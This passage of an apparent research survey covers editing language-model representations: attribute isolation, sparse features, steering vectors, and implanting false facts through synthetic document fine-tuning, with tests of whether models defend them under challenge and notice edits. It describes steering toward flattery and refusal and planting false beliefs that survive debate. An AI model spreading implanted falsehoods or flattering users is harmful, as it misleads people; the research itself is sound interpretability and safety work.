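DAS usually changes the model's answer about the city's country to the new one, but more than two-thirds of the answers about the city's other attributes change too. The penalty in MDAS prevents most of those other changes but lowers the success rate by 18 points. Like DAS, REMEDI is trained to produce the new answer, and its training includes no questions about the subject's other relations. A similar penalty might therefore make REMEDI's edits much more selective, though more of them would probably fail.

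Even MDAS couldn't separate country from language. Huang and colleagues found that this pair, like latitude and longitude, stayed entangled under all five methods that trained on labelled attributes. The isolation score of 82.7 only partly reflects this, because it averages over five other attributes. If four of them never changed, the score for language alone could be as low as 13.5. Language and continent, by contrast, separated well. In Llama-2, then, an edit that moves Paris to Japan is likely to also change the language the model attributes to Paris.

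If an edit changes Paris's country to Japan, whether the city's language should change too depends on what the edit is supposed to mean. Parisians would still speak French if Japan had annexed the city last year, but they would speak Japanese if it had always been a Japanese city. In either case, a city in Japan has to be in Asia, yet RAVEL's isolation score counts it as an error when the continent changes to Asia. RippleEdits would count it as an error if the continent stayed the same. A high isolation score therefore shows that an operator can change one attribute without changing the others, but not that the edited city's attributes are consistent with each other.

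Attributes also separate gradually as the vector passes through the layers. For the country directions that MDAS found, isolation rose from about 50 at layer 8 to 80 at layer 16 of 32. REMEDI edits well-known subjects at layer 1 of GPT-J, where the attributes may not have separated yet. An early edit might therefore be better at overriding a known fact but worse at leaving the others unchanged, though Huang and colleagues didn't test REMEDI or GPT-J.

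The learned directions didn't always work on new subjects. MDAS changed the colour of a physical object 61.5% of the time when it had trained on that object and only the wording of the question was new. It did so only 19.8% of the time for objects it had not trained on. An editor for objects such as olives and spoons would need directions that also work on objects outside its training data.

### Learned directions and sparse features

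DAS needs labelled examples for every attribute. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) might avoid this need. It is a small network that learns to express each hidden representation as a sum of a few *features* from a dictionary of many thousands. Ideally, one feature would stand for "in Japan" and another for "French-speaking", and an operator could change one without changing the other.

In RAVEL, the SAE averaged 48.6 for new subjects, about the same as doing nothing, while DAS averaged 56.5 and MDAS 60.1. But Huang and colleagues chose the SAE's features with a linear classifier, which, like any probe, can pick features that reveal an attribute without affecting the answer.

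Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, removed this disadvantage. They trained a mask to select the features that produced the right answers when swapped, using public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They also applied the mask to the individual numbers of the hidden representation, which needs no autoencoder. Half of the questions concerned the attribute meant to change and half concerned another attribute, so making no edit would again score about 50%. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at each method's best layer.

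| Method | Gemma: country | Gemma: language | Gemma: continent | Llama: country | Llama: language | Llama: continent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 67 | 70 | 85 | 64 | 70 | 83 |
| Mask on individual numbers | 65 | 58 | 71 | 59 | 64 | 80 |
| Mask on SAE features | 56 | 59 | 72 | 57 | 57 | 72 |
| Whole vector | 57 | 56 | 62 | 53 | 57 | 62 |

SAE features did no better overall than the plain numbers, and for the country they were hardly better than swapping the whole vector. Mueller and colleagues found similar results on their other tasks. DAS did best for every attribute, but even its country scores, 67 and 64, were not far above 50. The continent was much easier to change separately.

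How well an SAE separates attributes depends somewhat on its design. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and tested them on a version of RAVEL, using the example of making the model place Paris in Japan. The Matryoshka SAE did best. It learns features at several levels of generality, which may keep it from splitting a broad concept such as a country into many narrow features. SAEs also separated attributes better when more than 400 features were active at once, but researchers usually aim for 20 to 200 because people find such features easier to interpret.

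As an upper reference point in SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues used labels to train directions and a mask together, and reached 0.87 out of 1. This is much higher than the DAS results in MIB, but the tests differ. SAEBench includes the gender and prize field of Nobel laureates as well as facts about cities, and keeps only the subjects and questions on which the model does best. Its 0.87 therefore doesn't show that country and language can be separated that well.

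### Switching the whole identity

A very small change can make a model treat one subject as another. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for *entity cells*, single MLP neurons that identify a subject. A neuron here is one number inside an MLP sublayer, together with the input pattern that raises it and the vector it adds to the hidden representation.

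For each of 200 popular subjects, they ran prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and ranked all neurons by how strongly and consistently they were active at the end of the name. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top neuron was in the first six of the 28 layers for 99% of the subjects. Most misspellings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron as the correct spelling, and the name of Paris led to the same neuron in different languages.

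To test such a neuron, they replaced the name in a question with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?". They set the representation at X to the average for many subjects and then activated Obama's neuron. They used 109 questions that the model could answer when it saw the name. With the right neuron, the first token of a correct answer was among the model's five most likely tokens 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% for the average alone or another subject's neuron.

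The gap is far too large to be noise, but 63.3% probably overstates how well the method would work in practice. Yona and colleagues chose the best of nine activation strengths for each subject. They also included only the 131 subjects whose neurons had passed an earlier test, in which reversing the neuron's activity had to impair the model's recall of that subject. Reversing the Obama neuron's activity reduced a recall score for Obama from 1.0 to 0.12, while the score for Trump stayed at 0.996.

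The causal evidence is clearest in Qwen2.5-7B, whose instruction-tuned version has nearly the same entity cells. The results were weaker in Qwen3-8B and less consistent in the other model families. Some neurons also serve more than one subject. Japan and the Empire of Japan share one, as do Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid.

An entity cell gives access to all of a subject's facts together. Activating Obama's neuron can make the model name his wife, but it can't make the model name a different wife while leaving his birthplace unchanged. In that respect, it resembles swapping the whole vector in RAVEL.

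Yona and colleagues tried a more selective edit on one case. They searched for a vector to add at Obama's name that would make the model give a different person as his wife, and penalised any loss of six other facts, such as his birthplace and his vice president. The penalty serves the same purpose as the one in MDAS, but covers only those six facts. They also tested preservation on the same six, so the experiment can't show whether the edit changed the model's other answers about Obama.

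### Which attributes suit a linear edit

Linear relational embeddings work well for some relations and hardly at all for others. In GPT-J, edits made by inverting a relation's map tended to succeed more often when the map reproduced a larger share of answers, with a correlation of .84 across the 47 relations. It would help to know in advance which relations are suitable for this kind of editing.

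Rohweder and colleagues found in October 2026 that much of this is predictable from the subject alone. They placed names in a neutral prompt, such as "France is known for", and used what they call an *entity lens* to approximate how the later layers would turn the subject representation into an output. The lens uses other subjects of the same type but no information about any relation. They then checked how highly it ranked the model's answer to each factual question about the subject.

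On OLMo-3-7B, the median rank for a relation predicted how often a linear map reproduced the model's answers, with a rank correlation of .74 over 28 relations. The maps agreed with the model on 88% of capitals, 54% of company headquarters and 40% of currencies, but on only 7% of people's fathers or mothers and 5% of CEOs. Rohweder and colleagues conclude that a relation is linear largely to the extent that the subject's name already evokes the answer. A country's name evokes its capital more readily than a person's name evokes their mother's.

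The number of possible answers also affects how often a linear map agrees with the model. A map gave the same continent as the model for 92% of landmarks, probably because there are so few continents to choose from, even though the lens ranked continents rather low. For parents and CEOs, where almost every subject has a different answer, the maps did even worse than the lens predicted.

In the six other models they tested, the correlation ranged from .43 to .69. In Qwen3-8B, it varied from .24 to .73 depending on the wording of the neutral prompt. In that model and in GPT-J, converting the subject representation directly to vocabulary scores predicted linearity better than the lens did. This still supports the main conclusion, since that method doesn't use the relation either. But these results are only correlations, so they don't show that the linear maps work because of what the lens detects.

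Both studies also count an answer as correct if its first token is right, which can make a relation look more linear than it is. When asked where someone studied, OLMo-3 began its answer with "University" for 54 of 91 people. A map can reproduce that word without identifying the university.

Another experiment suggests why neighbouring attributes are hard to edit separately. Rohweder and colleagues tested 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city, such as Australia. The linear map for capitals gave the correct capital for 12 of them. When they kept that map's b but replaced its W with the one from the map for largest cities, it still gave 12 correct capitals. With b alone, it gave none. Putting the W for capitals into the map for largest cities reduced the number of correct largest cities from 12 to 8.

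The maps for the two relations thus use much the same information from the country's vector, and b largely determines whether the output is the capital or the largest city. If so, inverting W to give Australia a new capital would probably change its largest city too. Rohweder and colleagues made no edits, so this prediction is untested.

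## When an edit to one token can do the work of a prompt

A prompt adds tokens for the attention heads to attend to, while a representation edit changes the representation of a token already there. Zhu and Zhu (2026) proved in *One Token Can Be Enough* that, under certain conditions, the two have exactly the same effect on an attention head's output.

### Matching the output of one head

An attention head computes a *query* q from the vector at the position that is reading. From each token j that it can read, it computes a *key* k and a *value* v. (These are not the keys and values in ROME, which belong to the MLP sublayers.) The query and the key determine the token's weight a, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values:

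a(j) = exp(q · k(j) / √d)

o = Σ a(j) v(j) / Σ a(j)

Here d is the number of entries in a key. As a made-up example, suppose that values are single numbers and that the head reads three tokens:

| Token | Weight | Value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another token | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Subject | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Added fact token | 2 | 4 | 8 |

The products add up to 9 and the weights to 4, so the output is 2.25. Now take the fact token away and edit the subject so that it has weight 3 and value 3:

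(1·0 + 3·3) / (1 + 3) = 2.25

The edited subject has the total weight of the two tokens it replaces (1 + 2) and the weighted average of their values, (1·1 + 2·4) / 3. It therefore adds as much to the numerator and to the denominator as the two tokens did together, so the outputs are the same no matter what the other tokens contain.

An edit adds a single vector to the subject's representation, which changes both its key and its value. Zhu and Zhu start by moving the subject's vector two-thirds of the way towards the fact token's, because the fact token has two-thirds of the combined weight. That raises the value to 3 but the weight only to about 1.59, which would give an output of 1.84. They then add a vector that raises the weight to 3 without changing the value. The theorem assumes that some direction allows this, by changing how strongly the query attends to the token without affecting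 the value the head computes. Values usually have far fewer dimensions than hidden representations, so many directions don't affect a head's values.

### Queries for which the match fails

The edit is built for one query. A question about who designed London Bridge might produce a different query that gives almost no weight to a fact token about Arizona. If the other two tokens keep a weight of 1 each, the output with the prompt is (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5.

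The edited subject still has a value of 3, because a token's value doesn't depend on the query. The output is again 2.25 if the edit triples the subject's weight for this query too, and 1.5 if it leaves the weight at 1. The outputs would match only if the subject's weight fell to 0.2, so the same edit would have to increase one query's attention to the subject and reduce the other's.

The edit and the prompt still match when the query changes, as long as the fact token keeps twice the weight of the unedited subject and the edit still triples the subject's weight. For example, a query that gives the unedited subject a weight of 2 and the fact token a weight of 4 produces 18/7, or about 2.57, with either method. Each of these two ratios depends on only one direction in the query, so changing the query in other directions does not affect the match. Changes in the two directions that set the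 ratios cause an error at most proportional to the size of the change.

A longer prompt adds more ratios that have to stay fixed. When Zhu and Zhu lengthened the prompt or edited more tokens in tests on OLMo 3 7B, the query could change freely in fewer directions, and the mismatch between the two outputs tended to grow.

The theorem covers one head in one layer, with all other vectors held fixed. In a running model, an edit also changes the queries and the context in later layers. Each layer also has several heads, which apply different matrices to the same edited vector. Zhu and Zhu give an example with two heads where each head can be matched by its own edit, but no single edit matches both. Differences between heads can sometimes cancel when the layer combines their outputs, but this is not guaranteed.

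### What this suggests about named subjects

Zhu and Zhu changed the last token of the input rather than the name of a subject, so applying the theorem to REMEDI is an inference. A prefix prompt also comes before the subject and changes the subject's vector, which the theorem holds fixed.

Still, the example fits several findings about subject edits. In the example, the edited token needed more attention weight as well as a new value, and Hernandez and colleagues suggest that REMEDI's edit vectors are long because later heads have to attend to the result. The edited token also passes its new value to every query, whereas a query about another relation can give a separate fact token little attention weight. This could be part of why a prefix prompt preserved more of a subject's essence than REMEDI did.

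It could also explain why the prompt failed more often, since a head that should use the fact token may give it little weight too. An edit that perfectly matched such a prompt would also fail. REMEDI can avoid this because its edits are trained to produce the right answer rather than to match the prompted model.

### Brief edits that affect a whole response

The theorem led Zhu and Zhu to ask how long an edit has to last. They studied *steering*, which adds a vector to change a model's general behaviour, such as how polite it is. Researchers usually add the vector at every token the model generates. *Prefix Steering* adds it only at the last token of the prompt, or at that token and the next few.

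The experiments covered four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and five tasks: refusing harmful requests, writing positively, writing politely, and giving the final answer to a maths problem in either of two formats. Zhu and Zhu also measured the effect on accuracy, using the maths problems or a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Edits to one or five tokens often kept much of the control that continuous steering gave and generally reduced accuracy less, though continuous steering gave stronger control in some cases.

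A brief edit could also set the format of a final answer that came after long reasoning. It is unclear why the effect lasts. Later tokens may keep attending to the edited vector, or the first few words of the response may be enough to steer the rest. For example, after one single-token edit, a model began with "Sorry" and went on to refuse, but it might have refused after that word even without the edit.

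Whether edits or prompts worked better depended on the task. Prompts did well on positive and polite writing and on putting the final answer in a box. Edits gave stronger control over refusals and over writing the final answer as plain text. Zhu and Zhu suggest that models tend to box their answers, so an instruction to use plain text has to override that tendency. Similarly, a prompt in COUNTERFACT has to override a memorised fact, though none of the tasks above involved facts about a subject.

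An edit to fewer tokens generally has to be stronger. Suppose a head gives one token a quarter of its attention and another token the other three-quarters. An edit to only the first token must be four times as strong as an edit to both to add the same amount to the head's output, ignoring any change in the attention weights. This may be another reason REMEDI's vectors are so long, since it edits only one token.

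### Edits trained to imitate prompts

Another approach is to measure how a successful prompt changes the hidden representations and train an edit to make the same change. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, did this for personality traits and other general behaviour, while SAKE similarly takes its targets from prompted runs for individual facts. Heyman and Vandeputte had a model respond to an instruction, such as to flatter the user, and then ran it on the same response without the instruction. The difference between the hidden vectors from the two runs at each token shows what the instruction changed. It was large at some tokens and close to zero at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token.

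Their edit therefore varies in strength:

h_new = h + α · max(0, w·h + c) · z

The vector z is the direction of the edit, w and c set its strength at each token, and α scales the whole edit. Training minimises the squared difference from the prompted vectors, using only responses where the prompt worked.

The table shows how strongly three models expressed the traits, on a scale of 0 to 100. Heyman and Vandeputte adjusted each edit so that the text was as coherent as the text produced with the prompt.

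| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, difference between average vectors | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| One layer, imitation, constant strength | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| One layer, imitation, varying strength | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| All layers, imitation, constant strength | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| All layers, imitation, varying strength | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
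| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Varying the strength of the edit helps a lot when the edit is confined to one layer, but makes little difference when every layer is edited. Most of the gain from editing every layer therefore comes from imitating the prompt throughout the model. This fits the theorem's restriction to one layer, since a prompt supplies tokens that the heads can read in every layer.

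Imitation worked less well for instructions about format. With edits trained this way in all layers, models followed 49–71% of the instructions, depending on the model, compared with 62–86% with the prompt. Part of the problem is that some instructions contain a detail, such as the number of sections to write, which one fixed vector per type of instruction can't specify. Combining the prompt with a one-layer edit trained on the text of successful responses raised the range to 83–93%, but made the responses somewhat less coherent.

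### Where prompts beat edits

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared prompts with a wide range of representation methods and found that prompts won. The model has to answer an ordinary request while working in a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. As in the HyperSteer tests, an AI judge gives 0, 1 or 2 points each for the concept (C), relevance to the request (I) and fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

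3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

A response with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. A vector that makes the model write only about the bridge therefore fails.

With 500 concepts per model, the prompt scored 0.731 on Gemma 2 2B and 1.075 on Gemma 2 9B. The best representation method, which Wu and colleagues developed, scored 0.509 and 0.630. Adding the difference between average vectors scored 0.178 and 0.322, although these difference vectors were among the best at detecting a concept in text. As with probes, a direction that detects a concept well may be poor at changing what the model writes.

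Later work narrowed the gap. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) showed that sparse autoencoders had done poorly partly because of how their features were chosen. With better selection, the autoencoders came close to LoRA, an efficient form of fine-tuning, but LoRA scores below the prompt on AxBench. A-PSR, Heyman and Vandeputte's method of editing all layers, overtook the prompt, scoring 0.871 and 1.120. Compared with prompting, it expressed the concepts more strongly but gave noticeably less relevant answers on the smaller model.

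### Why REMEDI could still beat its prompt

The AxBench result doesn't contradict REMEDI's lead over the prefix prompt, because the two comparisons have little in common:

| | REMEDI on COUNTERFACT | AxBench |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT2-XL and GPT-J, which had no training in following instructions, and Llama-2-13b | Gemma 2 models trained to follow instructions |
| Task | Prefer a false fact to the original one | Answer a request and work in an unrelated concept |
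| Prompt | A bare statement of the fact | An instruction to include the concept |
| Training of the edit | 5,000 examples for one shared map | 144 examples for each concept |
| Place of the edit | The last token of the subject's name | Typically every token |

The result in the last row is partly due to the task. A request for a calming evening routine doesn't mention the Golden Gate Bridge, so there is no subject to edit. The vector has to introduce the concept while the model is writing about something else, and it can easily displace the answer. REMEDI's efficacy test wouldn't detect this kind of damage.

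The quality of the prompt matters in both settings. On COUNTERFACT, demonstrations or trained tokens around the statement brought GPT-J's success rate to about REMEDI's level. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two prompts on a task like AxBench's. With Gemma 2 2B, a prompt written by a language model for each concept raised the concept score by 0.96 and lowered relevance by 0.11. A fixed template raised the concept score by 0.77 and lowered relevance by 0.30.

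The model also mattered in the occupation experiment, where the prompt did better than the edit alone on Llama-2-13b and the edit did better on GPT-J. Nobody has varied one difference at a time, so we can't say which contributes most. Neither AxBench nor the comparison by Yang and colleagues included REMEDI.

### Networks that write edits from a description

Most methods in AxBench have to learn each concept separately, but HyperSteer, like REMEDI, can turn new text into a vector without further training. HyperSteer benefits from the language model's pretraining. In a small test by Sun and colleagues, it scored 0.733 on familiar instructions when it started from a copy of the model's weights, compared with 0.601 when it started from random weights. They suggest that adding the vector at selected tokens instead of every token could reduce side effects.

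Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, replaced the single addition with several smaller ones. Their method, FLAS, recalculates the direction after each step:

h(k+1) = h(k) + (T/N) · v(h(k), t(k), description)

N is the number of steps, usually three, T sets the total strength, and t(k), an input to the network, marks how far the edit has progressed. If v depended only on the description, this would reduce to adding one fixed vector, as REMEDI does. Because v also depends on the current representation, FLAS can make a different edit at each token and change the edit's direction from step to step.

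On concepts absent from its training data, FLAS scored 1.015 on Gemma 2 2B, well above the prompt's 0.762. On Gemma 2 9B the lead was small, 1.113 against 1.091. With a single step, its score on the 2B model fell to 0.837, so the extra steps account for much but not all of its lead there. FLAS also needed a lot of training data. Jin and colleagues found that it overtook the prompt somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 training concepts.

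*UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to turn random noise into hidden representations that fit a description. To edit a representation, it runs this process partly backwards under a description of the current state, then forwards under a description of the target. How far back it goes determines how much of the original representation survives. One description can combine several requirements, such as being concise and harmless. For a fact, the two descriptions might be "located in London" and "located in Arizona", which would specify what to remove as well as what to add. Shi and colleagues tested traits, concepts and constraints on the output, but not facts about named subjects.

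A method can score highly on AxBench and still have side effects that the benchmark doesn't measure. Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods and added tests of knowledge, mathematics, safety, social bias and truthfulness. On both Gemma 2 models, any steering method that expressed the concepts more strongly than the prompt also had larger side effects on average. The table shows some of their results for Gemma 2 2B. The first three columns show changes on the 0–2 scales for English requests. The last shows how much of the improvement in the overall score remained, as a share, when the requests were in four other languages.

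| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| Fixed prompt template | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 98% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 57% |
| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 43% |

The comparison probably understates what HyperSteer and FLAS can do, because Yang and colleagues trained every method on at most 500 concepts. Both networks improve with more concepts, and their developers used about 16,000. Even so, the table shows that a method can make a model express a concept more strongly than a prompt does and still produce worse answers.

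REMEDI's successors might also improve by starting from better vectors. REMEDI averages the representations of the words that state the attribute. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) found that such averages can be a poor source for ordinary steering vectors. On three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, vectors averaged over responses that already showed a behaviour succeeded about 20% of the time, compared with 48% for vectors from the last token of a prompt that asked for the behaviour.

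The difference was also clear for relations such as antonyms. A vector read just before the model produced "small" as the opposite of "big" was far better at making the model give antonyms than one averaged over text that already contained "small". The success rates are for the best layers and strengths that Ye and colleagues found, so they are somewhat optimistic.

A vector from just before the answer also contains information about the question and the format. Ye and colleagues removed much of this by subtracting the vector for the same question asked without the instruction or examples that called for the behaviour. On Gemma 2 9B, this raised the success rate of averaged vectors from 29% to 86%. REMEDI's trained map may already correct for some weaknesses in the attribute's representation, since it learns which parts of that representation affect the answer. A direct test would be to train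 the same map on vectors read just before the model writes "Arizona" and compare the resulting edits.

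## Whether the model reasons from an implanted fact and defends it

Most of the tests so far cover the edited fact or something a step or two away. Someone who really believed that cakes bake at 450°F would also program a smart oven to that temperature and dispute a recipe that gave 350°F. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models behave this way after an edit.

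*Belief depth* measures the extent to which an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in ordinary training. It has three parts. *Generality* is whether the model uses the fact in tasks and reasoning only indirectly related to it. *Robustness* is whether the fact survives scrutiny and argument. The third part is whether the model's hidden representations of the fact resemble those of true statements.

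### Twenty-four false facts, implanted in three ways

The facts come in four grades of plausibility. The cutoff is the date at which the model's training data end.

| Grade | Number of facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious (contradicts basic knowledge) | 9 | Professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the cutoff | 5 | In 2022, Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution |
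| Event after the cutoff | 5 | The uprising against Syria's Assad government in December 2024 failed |

Each fact comes with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which it is true. In the Kansas case (the voters actually rejected the amendment), the description includes a 52–48% result, high rural turnout and a six-week abortion ban. Slocum and colleagues implanted one fact at a time in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct:

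- **Prompt.** Claude wrote 20 system prompts, each meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers used the one that worked best.
- **Weight edit.** They broke the description into single claims, such as one that changes the best temperature for baking cakes from 350°F to 450°F, and inserted these with AlphaEdit.
- **Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF).** A language model wrote 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents in which the fact is true, at a cost of about $80 per fact. The researchers then trained Llama on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

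Without the web pages, the fine-tuned model brought up the implanted fact too often in unrelated conversations. Including them reduced this, and starting each synthetic document with a short tag that the model was not trained to predict reduced it further. The two measures together did not eliminate it.

### From the oven to the maintenance budget

Three kinds of question test generality. In the cake example, a *downstream task* is to write code for a smart oven or a web page with a sample recipe. A *causal question* is about heat safety in commercial bakery kitchens and doesn't mention the baking temperature. A *Fermi estimate* is a rough calculation from guessed quantities, such as how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. To use the implanted fact in this estimate, the model has to consider how long an oven lasts at 450°F. Claude judged whether each answer fitted the false fact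 or the true one, and the researchers excluded ambiguous answers.

Prompts and SDF both passed these tests for most facts, though they did worse on downstream tasks when the fact was egregious. AlphaEdit mostly failed. The facts from after the cutoff are weak evidence here because the unedited model also often chose the false version, which seemed more likely than the surprising real event.

The published transcripts are about another implanted fact, an invented psychological effect that draws financial traders to prices based on the Fibonacci sequence. For one question, the models estimated the yearly tuition revenue of graduate programmes that combine psychology and finance in the north-eastern United States. The SDF model cited the effect as a reason for the programmes' growth and estimated $66 million. The prompted model also cited it but estimated $23 million, almost the same as the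 $23.4 million from the AlphaEdit model, which never mentioned the effect. These are single answers, so the differences could be chance. But they show that a model can use an implanted fact in its reasoning without the fact changing the result much.

Facts implanted with SDF seem to carry over to indirect questions because the training documents are varied. When Slocum and colleagues trained on 40,000 paraphrases of the description instead, the model did about as well on direct questions but much worse on indirect ones. Varied documents may also state some of the consequences that the tests cover, so the model may not be inferring all of them itself.

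The effects of SDF don't always spread this far. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* used synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. These changed the sentiment of the model's answers to directly related questions, but not its answers to loosely related ones or its behaviour on downstream tasks. Opinions on such topics may spread differently from factual claims such as a baking temperature.

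### Under challenge

Slocum and colleagues challenged each model in three ways. They told it that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They asked it to find the error in a text that stated the implanted fact. They also had Claude argue against the fact in a four-turn conversation.

The prompted model often abandoned the implanted fact under challenge, while the SDF model kept most facts that weren't egregiously false. When told to answer from first principles, the SDF model still reported that the Kansas amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, but the prompted model and the AlphaEdit model both said that voters had defeated it. In the debate, the SDF model answered objections with more details from the invented story, whereas the prompted model eventually apologised and called its account problematic. Scialanga and colleagues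 likewise found that models abandoned prompted facts and ROME edits when the text contradicted them.

The challenges are somewhat easier for a prompted model because the doubtful claim is in its context. An SDF model that is told it has learned something false has no text to check.

Egregiously false facts were fragile even with SDF. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Across the 24 facts, the probability the unedited model assigned to the false answer explained nearly 60% of the variation in SDF's success.

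Longer reasoning made little difference to whether the model kept to an implanted fact. Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, and encouraged it to look for contradictions. They varied the amount of reasoning in four ways, up to about 1,200 tokens. The model switched between the implanted fact and the true one partway through in at most 10% of cases. In one answer it described 350°F as common advice but still chose 450°F. These results may only mean that current training doesn't teach models to question what they have learned.

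Evidence was more effective than argument at correcting the SDF models. They accepted the implanted facts much less often when a web search tool returned the true description. But a search that returned the false description also led the unedited model to accept it, and for most kinds of fact the effect was about as strong. The SDF models were therefore probably following the latest authoritative text rather than recovering a true fact they had retained.

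Models accept claims more readily from training documents than from prompts. Slocum and colleagues labelled every synthetic document as false and meant to mislead a language model. The label weakened the model's belief in the egregious facts but had little or no effect on the others, although the model could easily identify the documents as unreliable when asked.

### Evidence from the hidden representations

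To test the third part of belief depth, Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on 200 true and false statements about ordinary topics, using Llama's hidden representations at layer 35. They then applied it to statements about the implanted facts. An edit passed if the probe classified the false version as true and the true version as false. Prompts and SDF both usually passed, except on egregious facts.

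A probe can thus classify a prompted fact as true even if the model abandons that fact in a debate. The probe may be detecting which answer the model is about to endorse in the current context, and that answer can change when the context does.

In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues used SDF to implant 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 unedited topics. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics, with the other implanted falsehoods labelled as false, and tested it on the one left out. The probe classified most of the false facts as false, but it misclassified all the false ones about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it.

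Even where the probe succeeds, the model may not doubt the fact. The synthetic documents often presented their claims as surprising, and the probe relied partly on features related to how normal or unusual something is, so it may have detected that framing rather than any sign of falsehood.

### Training a model to accept its prompt

The weakness of prompts under challenge depends partly on the model's training. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about thousands of false facts. Each document followed a prompt that stated its fact in a marked field. They then put new facts in that field and asked questions that depended on them. For example, one prompt stated that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, and a question asked how high Canada's capital is.

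An answer counted only if it used the fact without naming the prompt as its source. The original model gave such answers to simple questions 9% of the time. When it accepted a false fact, its answer almost always named the prompt as the source. Training on 100 facts raised the figure to 65%, and training on 10,000 raised it to 86%. The facts in these tests were new but came from the same generator as the training facts. The trained model did less well on facts from two public datasets.

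On causal questions and Fermi estimates, the trained model came close to models given SDF for the particular fact, except on events after the cutoff. It cited the prompt more often than those models on downstream tasks, and gave in more easily when a user insisted twice that the fact was wrong.

Sutradhar and Roger also estimated which words the middle layers were making more likely. In the original model, a false fact in the prompt made words such as "false" and "wrong" more likely. In the trained model, a false fact had no more of this effect than a true one. This suggests that the training did more than stop the model from mentioning the prompt, though the model could still represent doubt without making such words more likely.

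As with REMEDI, adding a new fact takes almost no extra work once training is done. The method also appears to do less unintended harm to the model than ordinary SDF, which made models worse at telling real things from invented ones.

### What might carry over to REMEDI

Slocum and colleagues conclude that mechanistic editing fails to implant knowledge deeply. They list REMEDI among the mechanistic methods, but AlphaEdit is the only one they tested. Sutradhar and Roger also include REMEDI among such methods, which they describe as overwriting a fact in the weights without training. But REMEDI doesn't change the weights, and it does require training. Neither study edited a subject representation, so neither shows how deeply REMEDI implants a fact.

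Some of AlphaEdit's problems would probably affect REMEDI too. A short claim such as "the amendment passed by 52%–48%" doesn't identify the amendment, so the model can't connect it to the rest of the story. With a longer claim, the vector at the subject's last token contains information about all the words before it. REMEDI also inserts one attribute at a time, and averaging the vectors of a long description would mix its separate claims together.

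Distant questions are harder, because a question about bakery maintenance might not mention cakes. If the model mentions cakes in its own answer, a weight edit can act on that mention, but an operator using REMEDI would have to edit that mention and each later one in a four-turn debate separately.

REMEDI may do better than AlphaEdit when the question names the subject, as in a request for a cake recipe, because REMEDI's edits to everyday concepts also made associated features more likely. AlphaEdit was also at a disadvantage because it had to fit many claims about one topic into the same weights.

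The effect of plausibility should carry over, since REMEDI doesn't strengthen its edit when the old fact is well known.

### Whether a model notices the edit

Unlike a prompt, an edit vector adds no text that the model can quote or question, but the model may still detect that something has changed.

Asking a model whether anyone has altered its representations is a poor test, because an alteration can make the model more likely to answer yes to any question. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (*Detecting the Disturbance*, 2025) therefore showed models ten sentences, added a vector to the representations of one, and asked which sentence had been altered. The models answered correctly up to 88% of the time.

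In November 2026, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues ran a nine-sentence version on OLMo 3 32B (*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*). They added a vector, four times as long as a typical hidden representation, to every word of one sentence. Half of the vectors represented a concept, such as volcanoes, and half pointed in random directions. The model identified the edited sentence 89.6% of the time when the vector was added at layer 0, the first layer, and 37.7% of the time at layer 6, compared with 11.1% for guessing.

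A model could report which sentence was altered without any general ability to inspect itself. With the edit at layer 0, a linear probe identified the altered sentence 99.1% of the time. The probe had already reached 98.3% early in training, when the model's own answers were no better than guesses. Before training, with random weights, the probe was right 37.2% of the time. The architecture carries a trace of the edit to later positions, and the model learns to report it during training.

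The model doesn't seem to simply choose the sentence that looks least likely. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) disturbed one of two copies of a sentence. When they disturbed the second copy, most models gave the disturbed version a higher probability than the undisturbed one.

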